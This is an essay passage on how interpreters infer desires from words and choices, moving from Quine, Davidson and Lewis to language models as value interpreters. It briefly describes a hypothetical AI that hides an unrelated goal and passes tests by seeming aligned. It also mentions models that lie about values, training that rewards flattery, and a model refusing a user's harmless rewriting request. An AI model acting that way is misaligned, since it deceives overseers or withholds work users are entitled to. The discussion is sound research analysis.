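Quine's other argument concerns whole theories. Any body of evidence fits several theories that differ about unobserved things. A translator could find a match for every sentence about rain and rabbits and still attribute either of two such theories to the speaker, so some sentences would be true on one translation and false on the other. This argument applies more strongly to "I love cake" than to "Lo, a rabbit," because nearly every speaker who sees a rabbit will agree that there is one, but not everyone who sees a cake will say they love it.

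The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence does not single out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that a physical theory, once chosen, settles what there is, while the choice between translations stays open even after all the physical facts are settled. His reply depends on his view that the only facts relevant to translation are about how people are disposed to behave. Someone who thinks that facts about the brain also matter could accept his story of the translator and conclude only that listening to people is not enough to settle what they mean.

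Other critics object that Quine's conclusion applies even to a speaker's own words, although people ordinarily know what they mean. If he were right, "I want cake" might have no definite meaning even for the woman who says it. Quine still thought translation was possible in practice. A translator treats the speaker as a reasonable person who believes in rabbits, and chooses "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier.

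### Davidson's unified theory

Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what all of a speaker's sentences mean, starting from nothing. He called this radical interpretation. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter can't know the speaker's beliefs in detail beforehand, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. In the essay collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he adds desires and proposes a unified theory of all three.

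Davidson's model is decision theory, which already handles two unknowns: how much someone values each possible outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may give her a view, and a hard one certainly will. If she values the hard climb exactly halfway between an easy climb with a view and an easy climb without one, choosing the easy mountain shows that she thinks it more likely than not to give a view. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, showed how to recover both values and probabilities from choices between gambles. His method assumes that the chooser is rational and that the observer knows what the options are. Davidson keeps the first assumption but drops the second, because an interpreter who doesn't know the language can't tell what someone is choosing between.

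Davidson's interpreter therefore starts out knowing only which of two sentences the speaker would rather were true, not what either sentence means.

The interpreter first looks for an expression that means "not both," which logicians write as a stroke. If s | t means "not both s and t," then s | s means "not s." Joining a sentence to its own negation, as in s | (s | s), gives "not both s and not s," which is always true and so is no news to anyone. Nobody can rank both a sentence and its negation above a sentence like that, or both below it. For example, someone who would welcome the news that it will rain can't also welcome the news that it won't. Davidson argues that if an expression passes this test for all sentences, and its effect depends only on whether the sentences it joins are true, it must mean "not both," provided the speaker isn't indifferent to everything. The interpreter can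 then define "and," "or" and "not" in terms of it.

The next step is to measure how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is and how much she would like it to be true. Davidson borrows a method from Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence is roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. A sentence that is always true has a desirability of zero. Since either s or its negation must be true, their desirabilities average zero when weighted by their probabilities:

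prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not s) × des(not s) = 0

Rearranging this gives prob(s) = des(not s) / (des(not s) − des(s)).

Davidson compares "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow." Someone might find these equally welcome as news, because she already expects no war. But she would find news of a war far worse than news that she won't find a quarter. Suppose both sentences have a desirability of 1, while war has −999 and not finding a quarter has −0.01. The formula then gives a 99.9% chance of no war and about a 1% chance of finding a quarter. The interpreter can calculate these probabilities without knowing that one sentence is about war and the other about money.

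The interpreter works out meanings last. The interpreter identifies words such as "all" and "some" from patterns in what the speaker accepts, then looks for events that change how probable the speaker finds each sentence. If she becomes confident of a sentence whenever it rains nearby, and less so when the rain is hard to see, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If another sentence makes her more confident of that one, it may mean that there is a patter on the roof. The interpreter can work outwards from there to words less closely tied to anything visible. Once the sentences have meanings, the interpreter also knows what the speaker wants, because her desires were attached to those sentences from the start.

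Davidson expects some ambiguity to remain, but he thinks it is harmless. Different scales can represent the same preferences, and an interpreter can change some of the meanings they assign to a speaker's words if they adjust the beliefs they attribute to the speaker to compensate. He compares this freedom to the choice between grams and ounces.

However, a much larger ambiguity remains after every step. If the interpreter multiplies every desirability by −1, the weighted averages are still zero. In the example, no war and finding a quarter now have a desirability of −1, war has 999 and not finding a quarter has 0.01. The probabilities of no war and of finding a quarter are still 99.9% and about 1%. The test for "not both" gives the same result when desirabilities are reversed, so it picks out the same expression. Since the probabilities haven't changed, the sentences about rain keep their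 meanings too. The interpreter can therefore give the speaker the same beliefs and nearly the same language, but the opposite of the desires she seemed to have.

A method of detecting preferences that systematically mistakes preference for its opposite gives results as orderly as the right method does. This is the double negative that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Davidson says that a wrong method would yield nothing intelligible, which may be true of most wrong methods but is not true of this one. The interpreter avoids the double negative only by assuming from the start that the speaker is showing which sentence she prefers.

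### How an interpreter finds the word for "good"

Davidson warns against starting with value words to check the direction, because people express approval with all kinds of sentences. A farmer who says "This pig is fat" may be trying to sell it, and someone shopping for a car with a like-minded friend can show what she thinks of one by mentioning its gear ratios. Neither remark means "This is good." He therefore begins with preferences about plain sentences and comes to value words later.

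He thinks that accepting "It would be good if poverty were eradicated" is much like wanting "Poverty is eradicated" to be true. The match isn't exact, since judging an act good differs from judging that someone ought to do it. But it is hard to see how the two attitudes could be completely independent. An interpreter could therefore look for a word that the speaker applies mainly to things she would like to be true, and translate it as "good."

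An interpreter who assumed the speaker had the reverse desires would translate that word as "bad" by the same procedure. On that translation, the speaker honestly says that cake is bad, and eats it. This is the last row of the opening table, and nothing she says rules it out. The objection is therefore right that the observer can't translate "good" without assuming something about her desires, and so can't use the translation to discover which desires she has.

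The principle of charity excludes the reversed reading. Under this principle, interpreters should read a speaker as mostly reasonable and mostly right. Davidson extends it to values, holding that interpreters must find a speaker's values similar to their own in enough matters to make sense of the differences. On the reversed reading, the speaker wants hunger, pain and nuclear war, so her values are far too different to meet this requirement.

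Charity is a normative assumption, though Davidson denies that interpreters could choose a different one. He argues that we can understand people only if we share many beliefs and values with them, and that a creature we could not understand in this way would not have what we mean by thoughts. If so, anyone who understands others already relies on charity. But this argument supports only broad agreement, so it can't show whether the woman values her evening cake. Most interpreters have met both people who love cake and people who keep giving in to it, and either kind of person can share nearly all of an interpreter's other values.

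### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more to work with. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and wants to know what Karl believes, wants and means. This is not meant as a practical method. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the others, and he proposes six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy:

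- Charity: Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to by our standards, allowing for the different life he has led.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he should want to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expect the same of the people he talks to.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules should produce the meanings of all his sentences.
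- Manifestation: unless he has reason to deceive or keep a secret, what he is disposed to say should express what he believes.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of charity allows for disagreement. The test is whether some common set of basic values would produce roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs, and roughly ours given our beliefs. Even this is approximate, because upbringing can change basic tastes; Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

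These principles exclude all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, two of them through charity. Rationalization excludes the woman who detests everything she does, since she always makes the worst choice. It allows the woman who values doing exactly what she does at each moment, because she always makes the best one. Read literally, it also allows the woman who wants nothing, because if every action is worth zero, all are tied for best. Charity excludes both of these women, because few of us want nothing or value an action just because we are about to do it.

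In Lewis's favoured procedure, the interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour and the evidence he has met, treating his speech like any other movement. The interpreter assigns meanings to his sentences only afterwards. What Karl's words mean therefore can't serve as separate evidence of his desires, because the interpreter has settled those desires before knowing the meanings. Lewis also admits that he can't quite state a manifestation principle for desires, though he thinks there should be one. One candidate would be the assumption that people's statements of what they want are usually sincere and accurate.

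He accepts some kinds of ambiguity. He agrees that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, as Quine's rabbit suggests, and that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle, so different compromises are equally good. His possible example of the second kind is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two conflicting interpretations of someone's beliefs, desires and sentences could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that some principle was still missing. He acknowledges that this is a statement of faith by introducing it with the word "credo."

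The woman with the cake resembles the thief. If she eats a slice every evening and says sincerely that she would rather not want it, rationalization suggests that she wants the cake, while her words suggest that part of her desire is a weakness. Lewis's principles rule out interpreting her as dreading everything she pursues, but they don't determine how to weigh her choices against her words.

### Natural properties and "just more theory"

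Lewis later added another constraint in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that an interpreter should prefer to attribute thoughts about the more natural ones. If someone seems to want a long life, the interpreter should attribute that desire to them, rather than a desire for a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday and a long life if they were born on any other day. Both desires could fit everything the person has done so far, but the second groups together lives that have little in common.

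This constraint rules out contrived desires, but not necessarily reversed ones. Wanting to avoid cake is as ordinary as wanting cake, and involves the same concepts. Natural properties can therefore help an interpreter decide which features matter to someone, but usually not whether the person likes or dislikes them.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had a general argument against trying to fix what words refer to by adding constraints. Suppose that "the slice" refers to a slice of cake and "sweet" applies to sweet things. Now swap the slice with the Moon throughout, so that "the slice" refers to the Moon and "sweet" applies to the Moon instead of the slice. "The slice is sweet" is still true. By swapping things systematically, we can change what the words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Someone might add the constraint that "slice" refers to slices because slices cause people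 to use the word. Putnam would answer that this constraint is just more theory, because we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the others.

A critic could try the same move on the sincerity assumption. If an observer writes down "What people say about their values mostly matches their values," the critic can reinterpret "values" to mean whatever people hate. The sentence is then true of a woman who hates cake and says so in her own reversed language, so writing it down rules nothing out.

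Lewis answered Putnam that a constraint is a condition the interpretation itself must satisfy, not a sentence about reference that must come out true. This answer also protects the sincerity assumption, which an observer uses as a rule for changing probabilities. In the earlier cake calculation, hearing "I love cake" multiplied the odds that she wanted cake by nine. Once the observer has adopted that rule, the calculation favours one explanation over the other, even if someone reinterprets the words that describe the rule. Likewise, a robot whose designers have linked "Stay away from the laptop" to certain routes will take those routes however anyone interprets "away".

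Putnam could still ask what makes the observer's thoughts about values thoughts about values, but he could ask the same about the observer's thoughts of cake or tables, so the question gives no special reason to distrust what people say they want. The more serious difficulty is that Lewis's answer doesn't specify which rule the observer should adopt. The observer could just as mechanically apply a rule that took every statement about what someone wants as evidence of the opposite desire, and behaviour alone could not refute that rule.

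The arguments about interpretation therefore leave very different amounts open:

| Source of ambiguity | What it leaves open | Effect on what the friend should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quine on single words, and Putnam's swaps | What the words refer to | None |
| Davidson's choice of scales | Which numbers represent her desires and probabilities | None, since her preferences keep the same order |
| Quine on whole theories | Which less observable claims she accepts | Possible, but the general argument doesn't show that it arises for cake |
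| Reversing every desire | Whether she wants or dreads what she pursues | Reverses it |
| Lewis's conflicting principles | How to weigh her words against her choices | May decide it |

Only the reversal brings back the whole original problem, and it comes from treating speech as another part of her policy, not from anything peculiar to language. Quine's and Putnam's arguments about reference establish a smaller ambiguity, so Quine's "gavagai" example does not show that nobody can learn a person's values from their words.

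### What a community can settle

The woman learned the word "good" from people who use it to recommend food, praise children and thank one another, and an interpreter can study all of them. If the word means good when everyone else uses it, the interpreter would need a special reason to think it means bad when she uses it. The interpreter's dictionary therefore depends much less on her own desires.

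Davidson considers a learner who points at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may have the usual idea of a cow and have made a mistake, or she may be correctly using an idea that covers both cows and bulls. Comparing her judgments about particular animals with her community's can't show which is true, but related sentences can help. If she says "That's an udder" in front of cows but rarely in front of bulls, she probably knows that the animals differ.

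A listener can test "want" in a similar way. Suppose the woman says "I want cake" whenever she feels a pull towards it. She may use "want" for any pull, or she may use it for things she values and be wrong about cake. If she also says that she "wants" to scratch a mosquito bite but would be glad if the itch stopped, she probably uses the word for any pull. Her "I want cake" would then be true and sincere without showing that she values cake. Even a listener who knew what her sentences meant would still have to assume that she describes herself accurately.

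The wider group can also help an interpreter recognise an individual's mistakes. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares people to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware normally means that a particular number is stored in a particular register. In a defective calculator, that state may behave quite differently, and an engineer who examined only that machine would have no reason to give the state its usual meaning. Lewis says the state still has that meaning, because that is what it means in calculators of this kind.

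Lewis suggests that the same is true of desires. Karl might want fame because he is in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even though nothing he does makes this the best interpretation of him alone. Similarly, the woman could really want to leave the cake alone even if that desire never affects what she does. This gives the idea of a failed intention some basis outside her own behaviour. But Lewis holds that a desire can't fail to play its usual role in most people, because that role is what makes it that desire. His approach therefore allows for one person whose planner goes badly wrong, but not for nearly everyone's planner inverting their wishes. It also relies on choosing the right group for comparison. Lewis admits that it may be unclear whether to use all humans or a narrower kind, and that different choices could give different answers.

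### Looking inside the head

An interpreter who could see how a person makes decisions would have more to go on than their words and choices. Reading Alice's algorithm seemed to show whether she called in the poker game to win money or to flatter Bob, assuming its variables meant what their names suggested. But the program alone can't supply those meanings, as Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's essays. In Davidson's view, neither a computer's program nor a person's neurophysiology is enough to show what the system thinks about. An interpreter also has to see how the system's internal states relate to things outside it.

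This may be manageable for estimates. Suppose one quantity in Alice's head rises when her cards improve, whoever she is playing against, and another rises when Bob looks confident. An experimenter could change the cards and Bob's behaviour separately to find out which quantity tracks which. If only the first affects her call, the story about flattering Bob loses most of its support, which the call alone could not have shown.

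The old ambiguity returns for wants. Suppose Alice's brain gives each possible move a number, and she makes the move with the highest one. The natural interpretation is that the numbers measure how much she wants each result, but they could also measure how much she dreads each result, if she always does what she dreads most. Both descriptions fit the same wiring, so the experimenter has to assume that people generally pursue what they want in order to choose between them. Most people would accept that assumption about a poker player without argument.

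That assumption is less helpful with the woman and her cake. A scan might show that one process responds to the sight of cake, another responds to thoughts of the next morning, and only the second influences what she says she wants. This would help by showing that her words are not just another product of the craving. But both processes drive her toward something, and the scan would not show which one represents her values.

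### Preferences as a stance

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) doubts there is anything further to discover. A reader had suggested that simplicity might distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad ones and reliably fails, even if it couldn't distinguish the two pairs of mathematical functions. Armstrong replies that "this person has these preferences" is a stance, or interpretation, that someone takes towards the person for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world.

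Armstrong borrows the term "stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described treating a thing as a rational agent to predict what it will do. This works well for a chess program's moves, for example. Armstrong's preference stance is meant for deciding what would satisfy someone, and it doesn't assume they are rational. A stance that is good for prediction need not be good for this purpose, because a person and her exact opposite are equally predictable.

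One objection is that assuming people have ordinary wants and weaknesses helps us predict them. Armstrong explains this by supposing that our sense of our own goals and our ability to predict others evolved together. We understand people through built-in empathy. For us, "Thor is angry" is an easier explanation of a storm than electromagnetism, although an angry god would be much harder to explain to something that knew nothing of human minds. Similarly, an artificial intelligence without human empathy could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

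Davidson agrees that interpreters can't avoid using their own standards, but he doesn't conclude that an interpretation is merely a stance. He argues that the best interpretation is as objective as anything about minds can be, because we have no other idea of what someone's desires "really" are. Lewis holds that common-sense principles like his six define what we mean by belief and desire. On either view, if a machine's output described people as dreading everything they seek, that would be a misuse of the word "dread." Armstrong could accept that and point out that someone would still have to supply the machine with our concept of wanting, since it could not get it from predicting people.

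For such a machine, the three views lead to much the same practical advice. For the woman with the cake, there may be no single answer on any of them. On Armstrong's view, she and her friend could take different stances towards her evening slice without either getting a fact wrong. On Lewis's, the principles that define wanting could support different answers, so that how much she wants the cake is indeterminate. Davidson says that as a person's thoughts become less rational, we lose the ability to say clearly what they are. If her choices and her words conflict badly enough, even a more skilful interpreter might not find a clearer desire behind them.

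## Language models as interpreters of what people say they value

Armstrong imagined a machine that could predict people perfectly and still lack the concept of wanting. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, has better material to learn that concept from. People often write about one another's wants and weaknesses in novels, advice columns and family emails. To predict this writing well, a program has to learn when people call an act a slip rather than a choice.

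This suggests a way to interpret speech without first listing the rules of interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people share assumptions for telling values from errors, but nobody has managed to write those assumptions down. If a language model has learned them, an observer could describe to it the woman's evenings and what she says about cake, then ask what she values. The masks in the robot-arm experiments were a small use of the same idea.

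### The three anchoring tests

Armstrong's three versions of the anchoring experiment show the kind of judgement the model would have to make. Suppose a shopper offers $20 for a box of chocolates in one condition and $30 in another, and an agent bidding for her has to decide whether to reproduce the $10 gap. An agent that shared Armstrong's view would ignore the gap if it came from hearing a random number. It would reproduce the gap if it came from the seller insulting or complimenting her in public, and perhaps keep part of it if the exchange was private.

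In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong explains these verdicts by arguing that much of rationality is logic plus a theory of which situations count as the same. People don't fault someone for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because they accept that the time of day can matter, but they don't accept that a random number can. Logic alone doesn't determine which differences matter, and he traces people's views on this partly to the stories they tell about themselves. In these stories, people give a prominent place to a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, and treat small isolated preferences as quirks that someone could lose without becoming a different person. The $10 looks like an error because a calm laboratory test involves none of those emotions, whereas an insult does, and an audience adds the prospect of being judged.

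Economists often try to prove that a bias is a mistake by devising a "money pump", a series of trades that a person accepts one at a time but that together leave her poorer. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that this proof has a gap, because someone who greatly enjoyed being anchored might gladly pay for it, as other people pay to go to the cinema. We call anchoring a bias because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, and choices alone can't establish what people care about.

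Armstrong admits that his account is vague and that other people and cultures would draw its distinctions differently. He proposed that researchers first choose which emotions and stories are important. Language models reverse that order, because they form their categories from text first and designers try to correct them afterwards.

### A prior learned from text

In the terms of planners and rewards, the language model supplies a prior, a starting probability for each explanation of the woman's behaviour. Suppose that when people write about someone who eats cake every evening, they treat it as a pleasure 60% of the time and a lapse 40% of the time. Then she says "I only ate it because I was tired," a remark that, in the same writing, is four times as likely to accompany a lapse as a pleasure. The odds of pleasure to lapse change from 60:40 to 60:160, so the probability of a lapse rises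 from 40% to 73%. Both the prior and the reliability of her words come from what other people have written, whereas in the earlier cake calculation someone had to choose the reliability by hand.

Language models also affect Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity. They argued that a reasonable planner-reward pair has to specify every bias, and that nobody had a short procedure for extracting such a pair from behaviour. For someone who already has a trained model, "ask the model what the person values" is a short procedure. But "ask the model what the person values and reverse the answer" is only a few words longer, and it fits the person's behaviour equally well.

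The same double negative applies to the training text, because writing is behaviour too. People who had the opposite of our values, and always acted against them, would have written the same books. Anyone who uses the model must therefore assume that when people write about values and mistakes, they mostly mean values and mistakes. That is a normative assumption, but this single assumption can cover every speaker and every kind of remark, whereas Armstrong's rule about regret needed a new condition for each exception, such as a relative who is only being polite.

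### Predicting, identifying and caring

AI safety researchers disagree about how much of their problem this solves. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. He understood them to have said it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

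Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In a note added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says its argument is about how much would have to go into what an AI wants. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of doubting that machines would understand people. He said his claim was about something between understanding values and wanting to promote them.

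The cake example separates the abilities in dispute:

| Ability | What the system does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Expects her to say "I love cake" tonight and "Never again" tomorrow | It may give no verdict on which remark to follow |
| Identifying | Reports that the evening slice is a lapse, in a form that others can use | The verdict may be mistaken, or the report insincere |
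| Caring | Takes the cake away because that serves her values | It may act on a wrong verdict |

Barnett's claim concerns the middle row. He accepts that a system that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so it might not give a usable verdict. An observer who relies on a model's answers must therefore assume that both the model and the woman are sincere.

A critic in the discussion of Barnett's post objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That program would be just as short, the critic argued, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system and have access to all its information. This would help the woman's friend a lot, because a model could read ten years of her diary before answering.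 But the model would still apply a stranger's standards to the diary, just as a stranger who had read it would.

The rest of the argument was about the last row. One defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong goals. A system with a poor grasp of chemistry will make bad predictions, but one that doesn't care about people may still predict everything correctly. An opponent replied that training can penalise bad values as easily as false statements, if designers include enough moral examples. The defender then described a system that wants to do something unrelated, such as calculate digits of pi, and believes that doing what its programmers want will help. It would pass the same tests as a system that shared their goal. This is the same behavioural non-identifiability as in the woman's case, and asking the machine about its motives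 would raise the same questions about sincerity.

Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while Yudkowsky often meant what people would conclude after learning and reflecting far more than anyone has. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about the first and much weaker evidence about the second. Even on the first meaning, matching an ordinary person's judgement is more demanding for some questions than for others. Almost everyone would say that a burning house is bad, but people disagree about whether a nightly slice of cake is a pleasure or a weakness.

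### When the interpreters disagree

If language models had all absorbed one set of shared judgements, they should interpret the same words the same way. Companies already depend on this to some extent when they train models with written principles. In constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to criticise and compare answers, and its judgements help to train the next model.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's decision can depend on its reading of the word "harm". The researchers asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed not to know about a deadly epidemic and a lockdown asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 kept the doors shut to protect them. When the researchers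 said that some time had passed, it released the couple because confining them further might do more harm than good. The rule had not changed, but GPT-4 now counted confinement as a harm too.

For their main study, the researchers adapted 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in May 2023. Five language models from other developers judged whether real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two principles, one about equal rights and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85% of the conversations.

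Another of the five most disputed principles was that a model should minimise assumptions about the user that the dialogue doesn't support. This is a sensible rule for interpreting speech, but applying it requires judging which assumptions a remark supports. If the woman writes "I had cake again," one reader will think "again" implies regret, and another will think that's an unsupported assumption.

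He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. One was to tell every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They took twelve methods from legal practice. Judges given no method disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five principles tested this way, but only a few of the methods reduced disagreement on the principle about humanity's benefit.

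The other remedy was to rewrite the principles. The researchers had one model apply each principle using all twelve methods, and measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when every verdict is the same and 1 when two verdicts are equally common. A principle that an answer must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty had an average entropy of 0.265. This fell to 0.027 after the researchers' program changed the wording to "must not promote or condone". Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But a bread recipe clearly obeys the new principle and arguably breaks the old one, because it doesn't oppose torture.

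He and colleagues acknowledge that revisions can alter a rule's meaning and that consistency doesn't guarantee what its author intended. Revising the woman's own words carries the same risk. Interpreters might disagree about whether an evening fits "I want to be more relaxed about cake" but all agree about whether it fits "No cake on weekdays". A helper that replaced the first sentence with the second would become more consistent by pursuing a goal she hadn't stated.

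A larger study found similar disagreement about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial differences across most of the models.

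Three models then judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, with an average of 72%. The judges rated between 36% and 48% of the answers non-compliant, and judges that did so at random would agree about 52% of the time. The average was therefore only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary ones would probably produce more agreement.

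In one case, a model had to choose between what a user asked for and what would be good for them. The user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis so that friends would find it relatable. The model declined and suggested sharing the original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that this response complied with the Model Spec, which lets a model push back politely, like a "conscientious employee", when a request goes against the user's best interests. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the response didn't comply, because the Model Spec also lets users have their own material transformed.

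The Model Spec tells models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to assume the best intentions. Neither principle decides this case, because the letter of the request was clear and both judges could claim to defend its spirit. The woman's friend has the same difficulty when the woman asks for cake, and a written instruction to serve the woman's real interests would not remove it.

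Zhang and colleagues also found that models' priorities differed by company. When the Model Spec's guidance was ambiguous, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. The verdict on the woman's evenings might therefore depend on which company's model her friend used. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more. But agreement would not prove them right, because even a unanimous verdict could come from a shared tendency. All five of He and colleagues' judges, for example, tended to read rules broadly when they weren't told how to interpret them.

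### Letting the model ask

A model that is uncertain what someone means can respond with a question. Armstrong's plan allowed for this, and a language model can do it in ordinary conversation, so the woman doesn't have to guess what information the model needs.

A good question is one that people with different values would answer differently. Suppose the model gives equal odds to pleasure (the person values their evening slice of cake) and lapse (they regret it). If it asked "Do you enjoy cake?", perhaps 95% of people who value the slice would say yes, but so would 90% of those who regret it. A "yes" would raise the probability of pleasure only to 51%. The model could instead ask "If you had to decide at breakfast, would you order a slice for tonight?" If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second would say yes, a "yes" would raise the probability to 80%.

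The model gets these percentages from human writing, so each question relies on the same normative assumption as before. The breakfast question also favours what people want in advance, as the phone study did. Someone who thought people should judge cake while eating it would ask a different question and might get a different answer.

Questions can also create the preferences they are supposed to reveal. "Would you like some help with your evening cake habit?" may persuade a woman that she has a habit. If nearly everyone who hears it accepts the help, a program that searches for firm answers could count agreement caused by the question as evidence of what people already wanted. Armstrong used only short hypothetical questions for this reason. A long, friendly conversation can influence people much more, and the order of the questions alone can change what they say, as it did in the 1950 survey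 about journalists.

### Where the normative assumption goes

Using a language model to interpret what people say still requires an assumption about when to believe them. That assumption is spread across the choice of training text, the later training, and the decision about whose words count, where it is harder to see.

The text is not a fair sample of human lives. Suppose that of 100 people who eat cake every evening, 80 are content and 20 wish they could stop. Each contented person writes about it twice a year and each of the others ten times, which produces 160 contented remarks and 200 unhappy ones. A model that treated those remarks as a fair sample would estimate a 56% chance that any one of these people wishes they could stop, when the true figure is 20%. This error could occur even if every writer were sincere.

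In later training, companies have people rate a model's answers and train it to give answers that score well. Raters can tell whether an interpretation sounds fair, but they usually can't check whether it is true of the person it describes. If people like to hear that they deserved a treat, the training will favour that reading whether or not it is right. A company can write principles against flattery, but a model then has to interpret them.

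Someone must also decide how much weight to give a person's own words against the general pattern. In Nisbett and Bellows's study of a job applicant, outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as people's own reports, perhaps because both relied on the same popular theories. Those theories appear often in a language model's training text, so the model would probably repeat their errors. But in the study of choosing homes, people described their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices. For questions like that, the model needs to give weight to what the individual says.

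The woman might tell the model, "It isn't a lapse. I was tired and the cake was lovely." She could be correcting the model about something she knows best, or she could be saying what people say when they aren't ready to admit a problem. Human writing contains many examples of both. If the model always accepts such corrections, it will agree with whatever the craving makes her say, but if it often overrides them, it will tell her what she values based on what other people have written.

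Mistakes of this kind would be hard to notice. When a robot misreads "Stay away," people can see the mug go to the wrong place, but a language model that misread the woman would probably write a kind, well-argued paragraph that most readers would find convincing. She might even come to agree with it, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave sincere reasons for choices they had never made.
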